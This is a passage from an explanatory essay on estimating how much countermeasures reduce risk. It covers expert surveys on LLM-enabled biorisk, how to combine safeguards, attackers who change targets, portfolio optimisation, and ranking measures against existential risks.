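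This is weak evidence, because very few novices succeeded. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to five people with the internet alone and four who also had LLMs. A standard 95% interval for the true ratio then runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, which includes the forecasters' 2.25. The trial shows that 27% was much too high for the group with LLMs, but not how much of that error came from the baseline and how much from the effect. Parry and colleagues also warn that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

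The same forecasters disagreed far more about a risk that no trial could measure. When they estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, a quarter answered 0.005% or less and another quarter answered 1% or more, a figure 200 times as high. Two experts who gave those two figures could agree that a safeguard halves the risk, yet one would report an absolute reduction of 0.0025 percentage points and the other 0.5. The higher answer would almost entirely determine the average of the two, and the same problem arises whenever experts inflate their figures by different factors.

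### A survey that asked for absolute risk

An interviewer can ask for the risk without a countermeasure and then for the risk with it, instead of asking for E. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards.

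The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into giving forbidden help, and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. From these medians,

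E = (1.25 − 0.4) / 1.25 = 68%

The absolute reduction is 0.85 percentage points a year. Both figures are for the safeguards together, so a defender who could afford only one would need a separate figure for each.

The 68% is calculated from the median risks with and without the safeguards, so the typical expert may have had a different percentage in mind. Suppose three experts think the safeguards would cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 0.1%, and from 5% to 4%. The median risk falls from 1.25% to 0.4%, as in the survey, but the individual reductions are 20%, 92% and 20%, so the median E is 20%. An analyst should therefore calculate E for each expert before combining the answers.

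Having both of an expert's answers makes this possible. The analyst can calculate E from the two risks but can't recover the risks from E alone. The disadvantage is that experts must answer two questions about very small numbers. An expert who starts at 0.3% and rounds to the nearest tenth of a percentage point can only report a relative reduction of zero, one third, two thirds or 100%.

The two risks also show what the percentage is a percentage of. AI accounts for 0.95 of the 1.25 points in this scenario, and the remaining 0.3 is the risk the experts already saw. If the safeguards affect only the part due to AI, they remove 0.85 of 0.95 points, or 89% of it. In general, let N be the risk that a countermeasure cannot affect, A the risk that it can, and e the share of A that it removes. Then

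E = e × A / (N + A)

If AI added only 0.2 points instead of 0.95, the same safeguards would reduce the total risk by 36% instead of 68%, even though they worked just as well. E can therefore change with the baseline when the mix of causes changes. Similarly, a traffic signal that prevents most angle crashes reduces total crashes by a smaller percentage at a junction where other types of crash are common. An interviewer can avoid confusion by stating whether "the risk" means all epidemics or only those that AI makes possible.

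Absolute figures also help decide whether the safeguards are worth their price. An epidemic in the survey kills at least 100,000 people, so cutting its yearly probability by 0.85 percentage points saves at least 850 lives a year on average. At $5 million a life, the value used in the DHS lexicon's example, that is worth $4.25 billion. If AI added only 0.2 percentage points to the yearly probability, the safeguards would save about 180 lives a year, worth $0.9 billion. The benefits of a programme costing $1 billion a year would far exceed its cost in the first case and fall slightly short of it in the second.

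A regulator who sets a limit on risk needs absolute figures too. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of American aviation rules, which require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. An inspector who knows only that a new part halves the failure rate can't tell whether an aircraft meets that standard. The paper's method for AI risks is the opposite of Kantor's shortcut. For cyberattacks, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage, first without AI and then with it. This takes much more work, but a reviewer can see which number to dispute and can later compare the predicted losses with the real ones.

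Such estimates can go out of date quickly. In the 2025 survey, the median expert said the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, according to a follow-up test by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

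Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the estimate should then have risen about fivefold. But when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median was still 0.3%, even though the survey's definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The two groups had different members, so they may have disagreed. Or people may expect a hypothetical event to change their minds more than it does once it has happened. The same bias could then affect estimates of what a safeguard would achieve, whether the interviewer asks for a percentage or for two levels of risk, because both questions require the expert to imagine a world with the safeguard.

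## Countermeasures that interact and attackers who adapt

With $50,000 to spend, the laptop maker can buy countermeasures A and B together (20% and 50% of the counterfeit risk) or C alone (65%). At a baseline of $200,000 a year, C saves $130,000. A and B save $140,000 if their separate reductions can simply be added (70%), but only $120,000 if they work independently of each other (60%). Even with perfect estimates of E for all three measures, the firm also needs to know how A and B interact before it can choose.

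### How two reductions combine

B leaves half of the risk. If A removes 20% of whatever risk it meets, it removes 20% of that half, or 10 percentage points, which leaves 40%. In general,

Combined E = 1 − (1 − E₁) × (1 − E₂)

and each further measure adds another factor to the product. Simple addition is right only if A and B stop entirely different attacks. A then removes its full 20 points from the half that B leaves, which is 40% of the remaining risk. To beat C, A has to remove more than 30% of the risk that B leaves. An interviewer could therefore ask directly how much of the remaining risk A would remove in a firm that already had B.

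Without that answer, an analyst who defaults to the product formula may get a result that is too high or too low, because some attacks are easier to stop than others. Suppose half of all counterfeits are crude, half are skilful, and both kinds cause the same loss. The table shows two versions of A, each of which stops 20% of all counterfeits.

| | Crude fakes stopped | Skilful fakes stopped | All fakes stopped |
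|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| A alone, if it works on crude fakes | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| A alone, if it works on skilful fakes | 0% | 40% | 20% |
| B with the first version of A | 94% | 10% | 52% |
| B with the second version of A | 90% | 46% | 68% |

A and B work independently within each kind of fake. Across all kinds, the first version of A mostly covers what B already covers, so the pair does worse than C. The second version covers what B misses, so the pair does better than C.

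The product formula is part of some published methods. Jawad, Jaskolka and colleagues (2025), in *STRIDESEA*, use it to assess the security of an online system for vaccination records. They take it from Defect Detection and Prevention, a risk technique that NASA developed. They rate the effect of each countermeasure on each risk as 0, 0.5 or 0.8. Against tampering with stored health data, cryptography scores 0.8, and access control and file monitoring score 0.5 each, so the three together remove

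1 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.95

of the risk. Without file monitoring the figure is 0.90, and Jawad and colleagues therefore call monitoring optional. By itself it would remove 50% of this risk, but as the third measure it removes only five percentage points. Those five points are still half of what the other two measures leave, so they could be worth buying if the baseline is large.

Jawad and colleagues do not list independence between countermeasures among their assumptions. Suppose one tampering attack in ten starts with a stolen administrator's account, which gets the intruder past all three defences. At least 10% of the risk then remains, twice what the formula gives, although each rating could still be correct.

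Some measures achieve more together than either formula predicts. Suppose an alarm alone stops no burglars, a guard alone stops 10% because he can't watch every door, and a guard who hears the alarm stops 60%. Both formulas give 10% for the pair. A ranking by separate effects would put the alarm last, although it would stop another 50% of burglars at a firm that already employs the guard. The focus-group member who thought a weather forecast only as useful as the plan behind it described the same kind of complementarity. An analyst who suspects that two measures complement each other can list them as a single item, like the fence that is useless until it surrounds the site.

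### Why a priority list can miss the best set

Uncertainty causes a separate problem. In *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*, Cox (2009) argues that two common recommendations conflict when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. One is to choose the set of measures with the highest expected utility, and the other is to rank the measures and buy from the top until the money runs out. Expected utility is the average of how much the defender values each possible outcome, which may differ from the average in dollars.

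A small example shows why. Suppose counterfeiters will use either relabelled chips or cloned chips next year, with equal probability. The laptop maker has three possible measures, which all cost the same:

- A scanner saves $100,000 if the chips are relabelled and nothing if they are cloned.
- A firmware test saves $100,000 if the chips are cloned and nothing if they are relabelled.
- A supplier audit saves $45,000 either way.

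A cautious firm that can afford only one measure may well prefer the audit, which is certain to save $45,000, to the scanner or the test, each of which has an even chance of saving $100,000 or nothing. If it can afford two, it should buy the scanner and the test, which together save $100,000 whatever the counterfeiters do. The audit and the scanner would save either $145,000 or $45,000, which is less on average and less certain. The audit is therefore the best single measure but is not in the best pair, so no single ranked list can produce both choices.

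Scoring measures one at a time can fail even at a fixed budget. Suppose the firm has two plants and buys one device for each. Every device has the same even chance of saving $100,000, so any score based only on that information would be the same for all of them. But two scanners work or fail together, so they would save $200,000 or nothing. With a scanner and a test, exactly one always works, so the pair would save $100,000 for certain. Cox says that real scoring systems in homeland security, environmental protection and information security ignore these correlations, and so fail to spread investments across measures that would fail at different times.

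How much this objection matters depends on how much the defender minds uncertainty. If the savings add up and the defender cares only about the average, correlation makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The scanner and the test would each count as $50,000 and the audit as $45,000, and the list would be right at every budget. A national agency that funds hundreds of unrelated projects is closer to this position than a firm that one bad year could bankrupt. But if two measures act on the same loss, correlation also changes the average, as it did with the crude and skilful fakes. In Cox's later simulation, ranking by reduction per dollar came close to the optimum, but no reduction affected any other, so this problem did not arise.

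### Evaluating whole portfolios

Cox proposes comparing sets of measures instead of single measures, but the number of sets grows quickly. Ten measures form 1,023 possible sets, and twenty form more than a million. Egan and colleagues' experts took one to three minutes per judgement. At that rate, one expert would need 17 to 51 hours to judge all the sets for ten measures.

Guo and colleagues relied mainly on simulation. They drew on expert judgement to choose countermeasures, simulated their effects on a laptop supply chain, and used integer programming to find the best set within a budget. Integer programming finds the best solution when some choices must be whole numbers, here 1 for buying a countermeasure and 0 for leaving it out.

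In their simulated network, suppliers in California, Florida and Texas send five kinds of component to two factories. The factories supply two distribution centres, which serve 100 customers. Each customer orders one to three laptops a day, so total demand averages 200 a day. Each factory can make 150 a day. Between June and November, an earthquake closes the first factory once and a hurricane closes the second once. Each closure lasts 60, 90 or 120 days, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Guo and colleagues made the closures longer than real ones to make their effects clearer. While one factory is closed, the other falls about 50 laptops a day short of average demand.

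They simulated three countermeasures:

- **Extra output.** Ten days after the closure, the remaining factory increases production to 200 laptops a day.
- **An outside factory.** Ten days after the closure, a subcontractor starts assembling laptops, but its deliveries to the distribution centres take ten days instead of the usual five hours.
- **Advance stock.** In the 15 days before the closure, the threatened factory increases production to 200 a day, and the distribution centres reorder when they have 900 laptops left instead of 600.

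The table gives averages over 30 simulated years for the periods of disruption. An order is on time if it arrives within four days.

| Scenario | On time, centre 1 | On time, centre 2 | Filled from stock, centre 1 | Filled from stock, centre 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 37.6% | 36.8% | 32.8% | 32.9% |
| Extra output | 96.2% | 92.7% | 96.8% | 95.5% |
| Outside factory | 80.9% | 79.5% | 79.2% | 76.7% |
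| Advance stock | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

At the first centre, extra output removes about 94% of the fall in on-time deliveries, and advance stock removes 99.8%. These add up to nearly 194%, but buying both could improve on advance stock alone by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Advance stock performs best partly because the simulation assumes 15 days' warning of every disaster. Nobody can forecast an earthquake that far ahead. Guo and colleagues recommend extra output when there is no early warning, which would be the normal case for the first factory.

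To choose a portfolio, they calculated how many laptops each measure would supply to each centre in each period. The program then minimised

Total backlog = Σ max(demand − normal supply − Σ bₙxₙ, 0)

subject to the budget. The outer sum covers every centre and period, bₙ is the number of laptops that measure n supplies, and xₙ is 1 if the defender buys that measure and 0 otherwise. The "max" accounts for overlap, because laptops beyond the shortage count for nothing. If a centre is short of 50 laptops and two measures could each supply 40, the first removes 40 from the backlog and the second removes only 10. The formula does not allow for complementary measures, since each supplies the same number of laptops whether or not the defender buys the other.

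Guo and colleagues solved this problem separately for each of 100 simulation runs. With a budget for one measure, advance stock at the first factory was best in 69 runs and advance stock at the second was best in 31. (The published text names the first factory both times, evidently by mistake.) With a budget for two, advance stock at both factories was best every time. In a larger network with eight factories and six distribution centres, 18 different sets of measures were best in at least one run. The most frequent was best in only 25 of the 100 runs, and the next in 19.

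These counts don't show which portfolio a defender should buy. The program solves each run using full information about which disasters occur and how long they last, whereas a real defender has to buy in advance. A portfolio can also win most runs and still be a bad choice. Suppose portfolio P leaves a backlog of 10 in 60 runs and 500 in the other 40, while Q leaves 20 and 100. P wins 60 runs, but its average backlog is 206, against 52 for Q. The remedy is to use the existing simulation data to calculate each portfolio's average backlog over all the runs, or whatever other measure of risk the defender cares about, and then choose.

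Experts influenced which measures Guo and colleagues simulated, but the settings, such as the ten-day delay and the output of 200 laptops, were fixed. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Countermeasures in ICT Supply Chains Through Elicitation-Informed Simulation* (2023) used expert estimates to choose the settings as well, and studied counterfeit motherboards instead of natural disasters. The researchers first simulated inspections with many combinations of settings and recorded how much risk each combination removed. For each later run, they drew a random value from the experts' combined curve and looked up settings whose risk reduction matched it. They compared inspecting parts continuously to a fixed standard with making inspections stricter when a trigger suggests more counterfeits are arriving.

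This makes the simulation reflect the experts' uncertainty and lets it show what their answers imply for deliveries and product quality. It can't test whether they were right about E, because their answers determine its settings. The researchers simulated each scheme separately, so the results do not show how much the two would achieve together.

### An attacker who chooses the target

Unlike a hurricane, a saboteur may change targets because a firm has strengthened one of its factories. Suppose a saboteur will attack one of two warehouses, and a successful attack would destroy goods worth 100 at the first or 80 at the second. Without further protection, either attack is certain to succeed. The saboteur can see the defences and chooses the attack that does the most damage on average.

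| Countermeasure | Expected loss, first warehouse attacked | Expected loss, second warehouse attacked | Saboteur's choice | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | First | – |
| Halve vulnerability of the first | 50 | 80 | Second | 20% |
| Halve vulnerability of the second | 100 | 40 | First | 0% |
| Halve both | 50 | 40 | First | 50% |

Halving the vulnerability of the first warehouse lowers the risk by 20% instead of 50%, because the saboteur moves to the second. Halving only the second does not lower the risk, since he was not going to attack it. But once the first is protected, protecting the second lowers the risk from 80 to 50. Both combination formulas would combine the separate reductions of 20% and 0% into 20%, but the two measures together lower the risk by 50%. They are complementary because the saboteur can choose his target, even though neither affects how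 the other works.

If the defender can divide the protection, it should make the two targets equally attractive. Suppose each percentage point of vulnerability costs the same to remove at either warehouse, and the defender can afford to remove 50 points. Removing 33⅓ at the first and 16⅔ at the second leaves an expected loss of about 66.7 at both, so the risk falls by a third. Moving money from one warehouse to the other would raise the expected loss at the one that lost protection, and the saboteur would attack there.

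If the saboteur picked a warehouse at random instead, the original risk would be 90. Halving the first warehouse's vulnerability would remove 25, halving the second's would remove 20, and doing both would remove 45, exactly the sum of the two. So even an expert who knows everything about the locks can't say whether protecting the first warehouse removes 20% or 28% of the risk without knowing how the saboteur chooses.

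The warehouses illustrate several of the objections in Cox's 2008 critique of multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. Lowering the vulnerability of the first warehouse changes the threat to both, so the factors are correlated and the threat has no single correct value. An analyst who held the threats fixed at their values before any protection, 1 for the first warehouse and 0 for the second, would conclude that protecting the first reduces risk by 50% and that protecting the second never reduces it. The risks are also not additive. Each warehouse would lose its full value if attacked, but the saboteur attacks only one, so the total risk is 100, not 180. Keisler and Linkov, in *Managing a Portfolio of Risks*, give simple addition as an example of the simplified assumptions that traditional management methods use to combine risks.

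### Replacing a fixed probability of attack

Cox's proposed alternative is a two-level optimisation. For every defence it can afford, the defender works out the attacker's best response, then chooses the defence with the lowest resulting loss:

Choose x to minimise [the maximum over a of L(x, a)]

Here x is the defence, a is the attack and L is the expected loss. The warehouse table is a small model of this kind. Such a model has to specify what the attacker wants and knows, but it does not require a separate estimate of the threat to each target, because the attack follows from the defender's choice.

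What the attacker knows can reverse the best choice. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example that could apply to two port cities. An attack has a 30% chance of success at the first port and a 60% chance at the second, and would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect one port heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000 at either port. The attacker cares only about success, so the second port seems the obvious one to protect.

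Now suppose he can find out in advance whether an attack on the second port would succeed. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case he attacks that port. Otherwise he attacks the first port, with a 30% chance of success. Protecting only the second port saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Protecting both saves (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000, or 576,000. The next table extends their calculation to the number of deaths that would still occur, depending on what the attacker can find out. In the last row, he attacks the first port if both attacks would succeed.

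| What the attacker can find out | Expected deaths, second port heavily protected | Expected deaths, both lightly protected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on the second port would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether an attack on either port would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When the defender can't tell which case applies, Brown and Cox recommend a robust choice, meaning the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that is light protection at both ports. But if the attacker can find out nothing useful, twice as many people die with this option as with heavy protection at the second port.

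Planning for the worst case can waste what the defender does know about the attacker. Adversarial risk analysis uses that knowledge by treating the attacker's goals and beliefs as uncertain quantities. Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity*, calculate the probability of each attack in four steps:

1. Fix a portfolio of defences, e.
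2. Draw a possible set of goals and beliefs for the attacker from the range the defender considers plausible.
3. Find the attack that would suit that attacker best, given e.
4. Repeat many times, and take the share of draws in which attack t comes out best as its probability, p(t | e).

The defender repeats this for each portfolio, so the threat is a result of the analysis and changes with the defences.

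In the warehouse example, the method can show that protecting a target raises the defender's risk. Suppose destroying the first warehouse is worth 100 to the saboteur, but the defender thinks the second could be worth anything from 40 to 120 to him, with every value equally likely. Without protection, the saboteur attacks the second only if it is worth more than 100 to him, which has a 25% chance. The defender's risk is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80, or 95. If the defender halves the vulnerability of the first warehouse, the chance that the saboteur attacks the second rises to 87.5%, and the risk falls to about 76. If the defender halves only the vulnerability of the second, the saboteur always attacks the first, and the risk rises to 100. This measure has a negative E because it diverts attacks from the second warehouse, where the defender would lose 80, to the first, where the defender would lose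 100. Halving both vulnerabilities lowers the risk to 47.5.

Rios Insua and colleagues illustrate their method with a Spanish document-management firm that has 60 employees and 90 computers. A competitor might flood the firm's website with traffic to win its customers. They simulate the competitor's decision but treat fire and computer viruses as accidents, because most viruses aren't aimed at a particular firm. The firm chooses its insurance together with its security measures, since better security can lower the premium. For a firm that can also respond once an attack has begun, they add a third stage in which it chooses how to recover.

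The method still depends on judgement, since somebody has to decide which goals and beliefs are plausible for the attacker. Some analysts would rather keep estimating attack probabilities directly. Ezell et al., in *Improving Homeland Security Decisions*, defend probabilistic risk analysis for terrorism while acknowledging its limits, and want to test alternatives alongside it. Brown and Cox's objection that attackers know things analysts don't is hard to answer if the aim is a single accurate probability. It is weaker when the analysis covers a range of possible attackers, because the defender can include attackers who have learned something useful, even if the defender doesn't know what it is.

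### Asking for the reduction after the attacker responds

Kantor's question still works when attackers adapt, if the interviewer defines E as the share of expected loss that a measure removes after attackers have adjusted to it. For the saboteur who wants to do the most damage, the correct answers are 20% for protecting the first warehouse alone, 0% for the second alone and 50% for both. The defender can still divide these figures by cost without knowing how often sabotage happens.

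A specialist in locks may have good evidence that a new lock halves the chance of a successful break-in, but getting from there to 20% requires knowing what else the saboteur could attack, how well defended it is, what he wants and whether he would notice the lock. The answer is very sensitive to these facts. If the second warehouse held goods worth 60 instead of 80, the same lock at the first would reduce the risk by 40%. If they were worth 95, the reduction would be 5%. Kantor argues for asking about E on the grounds that experts know more about countermeasures than about attacks, but this version of the question requires them to know about both.

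The expert also needs to know whose losses to count. If the second warehouse belongs to another company, a lock that sends the saboteur there removes all of the first company's risk but only 20% of the two companies' combined risk. A security manager would naturally estimate the reduction in their own company's risk, but a government agency dividing grants between cities needs the reduction in the cities' combined risk.

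The interviewer must again say which defences are already in place, because protecting the second warehouse removes no risk by itself but removes 30% of the original risk once the first has its lock. With many measures, there are the same 1,023 portfolios to ask about as before, and each requires a judgement about the attacker as well as the equipment.

It is more practical for experts to estimate how much a measure would reduce the damage from a given kind of attack on a given target, and for the analyst to model how attackers would respond. *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism*, from the CREATE research centre at the University of Southern California, uses a similar division. It separates the benefit of a countermeasure into deterrence, which changes the probability of an attack; lower vulnerability, through a change in the probability of detection; and milder consequences. This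 confines most of the guesswork about the attacker to deterrence.

The frequency of attacks still cancels out of the percentages, as long as the defences only redirect the saboteur and don't persuade him to give up. But the analyst does need to know the warehouses' relative values, 100 to 80, because that ratio determines when the saboteur switches targets.

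## Adding up several risks

The relative sizes of two risks also matter when no attacker is choosing between them. Suppose the laptop maker expects to lose $100,000 a year to counterfeit parts and $10,000 a year to flooding, and can afford only one of two measures that cost the same. Extra parts testing would remove 10% of the counterfeit risk, and a flood barrier would remove 60% of the flood risk. Testing would save $10,000 a year and the barrier $6,000, so testing is the better purchase, although the barrier's relative risk reduction is six times as large. If the firm compared only the percentages, it would choose wrongly even if experts had estimated them perfectly.

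Kantor saw this limit. Right after suggesting the direct question about E, he adds "unfortunately" that defenders must usually consider more than one risk. Let Rₜ be the baseline of threat t, and let Eᵢₜ be the share of it that countermeasure i removes. Then

Total reduction from i = Σ Rₜ × Eᵢₜ

where the sum covers all the threats. With two threats, the total is R₁Eᵢ₁ + R₂Eᵢ₂, so the baselines no longer cancel as a single one did.

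### What the experts still have to supply

Dividing every total by the sum of all the baselines does not change the order, and it turns the formula into a weighted average:

Overall Eᵢ = Σ qₜ × Eᵢₜ, where qₜ = Rₜ / (R₁ + R₂ + …)

The weights qₜ are the baseline shares. Counterfeits make up 100/110, or about 91%, of the firm's total risk, and floods make up the other 9%. X removes 9.1% of the total and Y removes 5.5%. Baselines of 1,000 and 100 would give the same two percentages, so experts need to supply only the relative sizes of the risks, once the analyst has chosen a common unit for them.

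Kantor's condition that all estimates share one inflation factor now has to hold across threats, which is much harder to satisfy. There is no reason to expect a hydrologist who works from river records and a security manager who guesses at the number of counterfeiters to be wrong by the same factor. If the flood estimate is right but the manager's is three times too high, the true counterfeit baseline is about 33. X then saves only 3.3, and the firm should have bought the barrier. The shortcut let the defender avoid asking how common attacks are, but with several threats the defender has to answer part of that question.

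Asking experts how many times larger one risk is than another can also mislead if the answer is an average of the possible ratios. The analyst should average each baseline first and then divide. Suppose the baselines for counterfeits and floods are independent, and each is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000. The ratio of counterfeits to floods is then 1 with probability 1/2, 100 with probability 1/4 and 0.01 with probability 1/4, which averages about 25.5. The ratio of floods to counterfeits has the same average, so each risk would seem to be about 25 times as large as the other. Both baselines average 505, so the ratio the firm needs is 1.

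### Break-even values

Often a rough idea of the ratio is enough. Y saves more than X when 60% of the flood risk exceeds 10% of the counterfeit risk, which happens when the flood baseline is more than one sixth of the counterfeit baseline. If the experts put floods anywhere between a twentieth and an eighth of counterfeits, the firm can buy X and stop asking. When the costs differ, Y has the better reduction-to-cost ratio if

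R₂ / R₁ > (E_X / c_X) / (E_Y / c_Y)

If the barrier cost half as much as the testing programme, it would rank first when the flood risk was more than a twelfth of the counterfeit risk. In the earlier example, countermeasure A reduces the counterfeit risk by 20%, and diversified transport reduces the weather risk by 30% at the same cost. Transport is therefore better if the weather risk is more than two thirds of the counterfeit risk.

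Measures that act on both threats add more break-even points. Suppose the firm could also buy Z, a reserve stock of vetted parts stored on higher ground, for the same price. Z removes 5% of the counterfeit risk and 40% of the flood risk. The table shows how much risk each measure removes when the counterfeit baseline is 100.

| Flood baseline | X (parts testing) | Y (flood barrier) | Z (reserve stock) | Best choice |
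|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 9 | X |
| 15 | 10 | 9 | 11 | Z |
| 20 | 10 | 12 | 13 | Z |
| 30 | 10 | 18 | 17 | Y |

X is best when the baseline risk from floods is less than one eighth of that from counterfeits, Y is best when it is more than a quarter, and Z is best in between. X and Y break even at one sixth, but this no longer affects which measure to buy, because Z beats both there. If one measure removes at least as large a share of every threat as another and costs no more, it never ranks lower, whatever the baselines are.

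A mistake near a break-even value makes little difference. If the flood baseline is 15 and the firm buys X instead of Z, it saves 1 less. A mistake matters more when the estimate is far off. If the firm buys Y when the flood baseline is 5, it saves 3 instead of 10. More research into the baselines is therefore worthwhile when the plausible range extends well past a break-even value on both sides. If the firm can't do that research, it can use the average baseline. If the flood baseline is equally likely to be 5 or 35, the average is 20, and Z saves the most on average.

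### A published sum without weights

Youssef (2020), in *A Framework for Cloud Security Risk Management Based on the Business Objectives*, offers a method for companies considering moving their data and software to a cloud provider. Its example is a telecommunications company with five security risks. A panel estimates how likely each risk is and how much it would harm each of four business objectives, on a scale from 0 to 1. A risk's "level" is its likelihood times the weighted average of those harms. Account hijacking, for instance, has a likelihood of 0.6 and a weighted average harm of 0.765, so its level is 0.46. The company then takes measures against the two largest risks.

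| Risk | Level before | Relative reduction | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account hijacking | 0.46 | 98% | 0.01 |
| Data leakage | 0.11 | 0% | 0.11 |
| Denial of service | 0.12 | 0% | 0.12 |
| Insecure migration of virtual machines | 0.50 | 90% | 0.05 |
| Sniffing and spoofing on virtual networks | 0.11 | 0% | 0.11 |
| Total | 1.30 | 69% | 0.40 |

Youssef also defines a "Global Risk Reduction", the unweighted sum of the relative reductions, which here is 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88. A company that eliminated all five risks would score 5, so the score isn't a percentage. Dividing 1.88 by 5 gives 38%, which would be the overall reduction if the five risks were equally large. The actual overall reduction is 69% because the two treated risks made up 74% of the total.

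The unweighted sum assumes that all risks have the same baseline. If the company had achieved the same 98% and 90% reductions against data leakage and network sniffing, the Global Risk Reduction would again be 1.88, but the total risk level would have fallen by only about 0.2, or roughly 15%. The sum also depends on how the panel divides up the risks. If the panel listed the hijacking of staff accounts and of customer accounts separately, the same protection would count twice and the score would rise to 2.86. A weighted sum would stay the same because the original baseline would be split between the two risks.

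The mistake does no damage in the paper's example. The total level, which falls from 1.30 to 0.40, already includes the likelihoods, the harms and the weights of the objectives. The company treats risks whose levels exceed 0.25, and calculates the 1.88 only after choosing its measures. But a company that used that score to compare two security programmes could easily choose the worse one. The formula can be corrected by multiplying each reduction by the level of its risk, which gives 0.46 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.90, or 69% of 1.30. The threshold of 0.25 also has a weakness, because splitting account hijacking into two risks of 0.23 would make both acceptable without treatment.

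NASA's Defect Detection and Prevention, the technique from which Jawad and colleagues took their product formula, does include the weights. The University of Waterloo's *Requirement Risk Analysis in Software Development Projects* (2007), a student tutorial on the technique, gives the total effect of a measure as

Overall effect = Σ reduction × criticality

The criticality of a risk is its likelihood times its weighted impact on the project's requirements, so it corresponds to Youssef's level. According to the tutorial, however, users set the likelihood to 1.0 in most cases. A defect that is almost certain to occur then gets the same criticality as an equally harmful one with a likelihood of 1%. FEMA lost information in the same way when it set vulnerability to 1.0 for every city.

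The weights on the requirements can matter too. In *Optimizing the Design of Spacecraft Systems using risk as currency*, a paper from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Cornford, Dunphy and Feather (2002) caution that changing them can have "significant effects upon the risk balance". A break-even value shows whether a particular decision is sensitive to them. In Youssef's example, one measure removes 90% of the hijacking risk and another removes 90% of the migration risk. At equal cost, the migration measure ranks first because migration's baseline is 0.50 and hijacking's is 0.46. Once the likelihoods are included, hijacking does more harm than migration to only one of the four objectives, profitability. With the other three weighted equally, profitability would need more than about 62% of the total weight to reverse the order. The panel gave it 30%, so its members could disagree considerably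 about the weights and still agree on the measure.

### When any one catastrophe ends everything

Adding expected losses makes sense if a second disaster does further damage after the first. A flood, for example, costs the laptop maker money whether or not counterfeits already have. But if either event alone would bankrupt the firm, the sum counts the same loss twice in cases where both happen.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, study the extreme case, in which each catastrophe would end humanity. What matters then is the probability of surviving all of them. If the risks are independent, that is the product of the separate survival probabilities:

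S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

In their example, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe (here, a plague) and a 40% chance of surviving another (here, an asteroid). One project would raise the chance of surviving the plague to 9%, and a rival project would raise the chance of surviving the asteroid to 80%.

| | Plague project (4% to 9%) | Asteroid project (40% to 80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | 5 points | 40 points |
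| Relative risk reduction (E) | 5.2% | 66.7% |
| Survival multiplied by | 2.25 | 2 |
| Chance of surviving both | 3.6% | 3.2% |

Without either project, the chance of surviving both risks is 1.6%. Humanity is more likely to survive with the plague project than with the asteroid project, even though the asteroid project scores far better on both absolute and relative risk reduction. Only the third row ranks the two correctly. Raising one survival probability from s to s′ multiplies the overall chance of survival by s′/s, whatever the other probabilities are, so the project with the larger proportional gain in survival raises that chance more.

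Experts can still help by estimating E, but the analyst has to weight it differently. A measure that removes a share E of the risk 1 − s raises survival to s + E × (1 − s), so

s′/s = 1 + E × (1 − s)/s

The last fraction is the odds of the catastrophe, which are 24 for the plague and 1.5 for the asteroid. Multiplying these odds by E gives gains of 125% for the plague and 100% for the asteroid. The formula therefore weights E by the odds, whereas the ordinary sum would use the probability.

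Odds depend on the absolute level of a risk, so inflating every probability by the same factor can change the ranking of countermeasures. Suppose the plague has a 5% probability and the asteroid 1%, and the defender must choose between removing 10% of the plague risk and 60% of the asteroid risk. The asteroid measure is slightly better, with a survival probability of 94.6% against 94.5%. An analyst who inflated both risks tenfold, to 50% and 10%, would wrongly choose the plague measure, because the survival probabilities would then be 48% with the asteroid measure and 49.5% with the plague measure. Kantor's condition of a shared inflation factor is sufficient when losses add up, but not here.

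### Dividing a budget among such risks

Elga and colleagues also derive the best way to split a budget T. Spending vᵢ on risk i raises its survival probability from sᵢ to sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ. They call aᵢ the risk's addressability, meaning how much survival each unit of money buys. The model assumes constant returns, and a budget too small to eliminate any single risk. One more unit of spending then increases overall survival by the proportion

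aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ) = 1 / (cᵢ + vᵢ), where cᵢ = sᵢ/aᵢ

Elga and colleagues call c the "complacency" that a risk deserves. It is high when survival is already likely or when money achieves little. The defender should start with the risk that has the lowest c and spend on it until c + v reaches the c of the next risk, then spend on both equally, and so on until the money runs out. If k risks receive money, each of them gets

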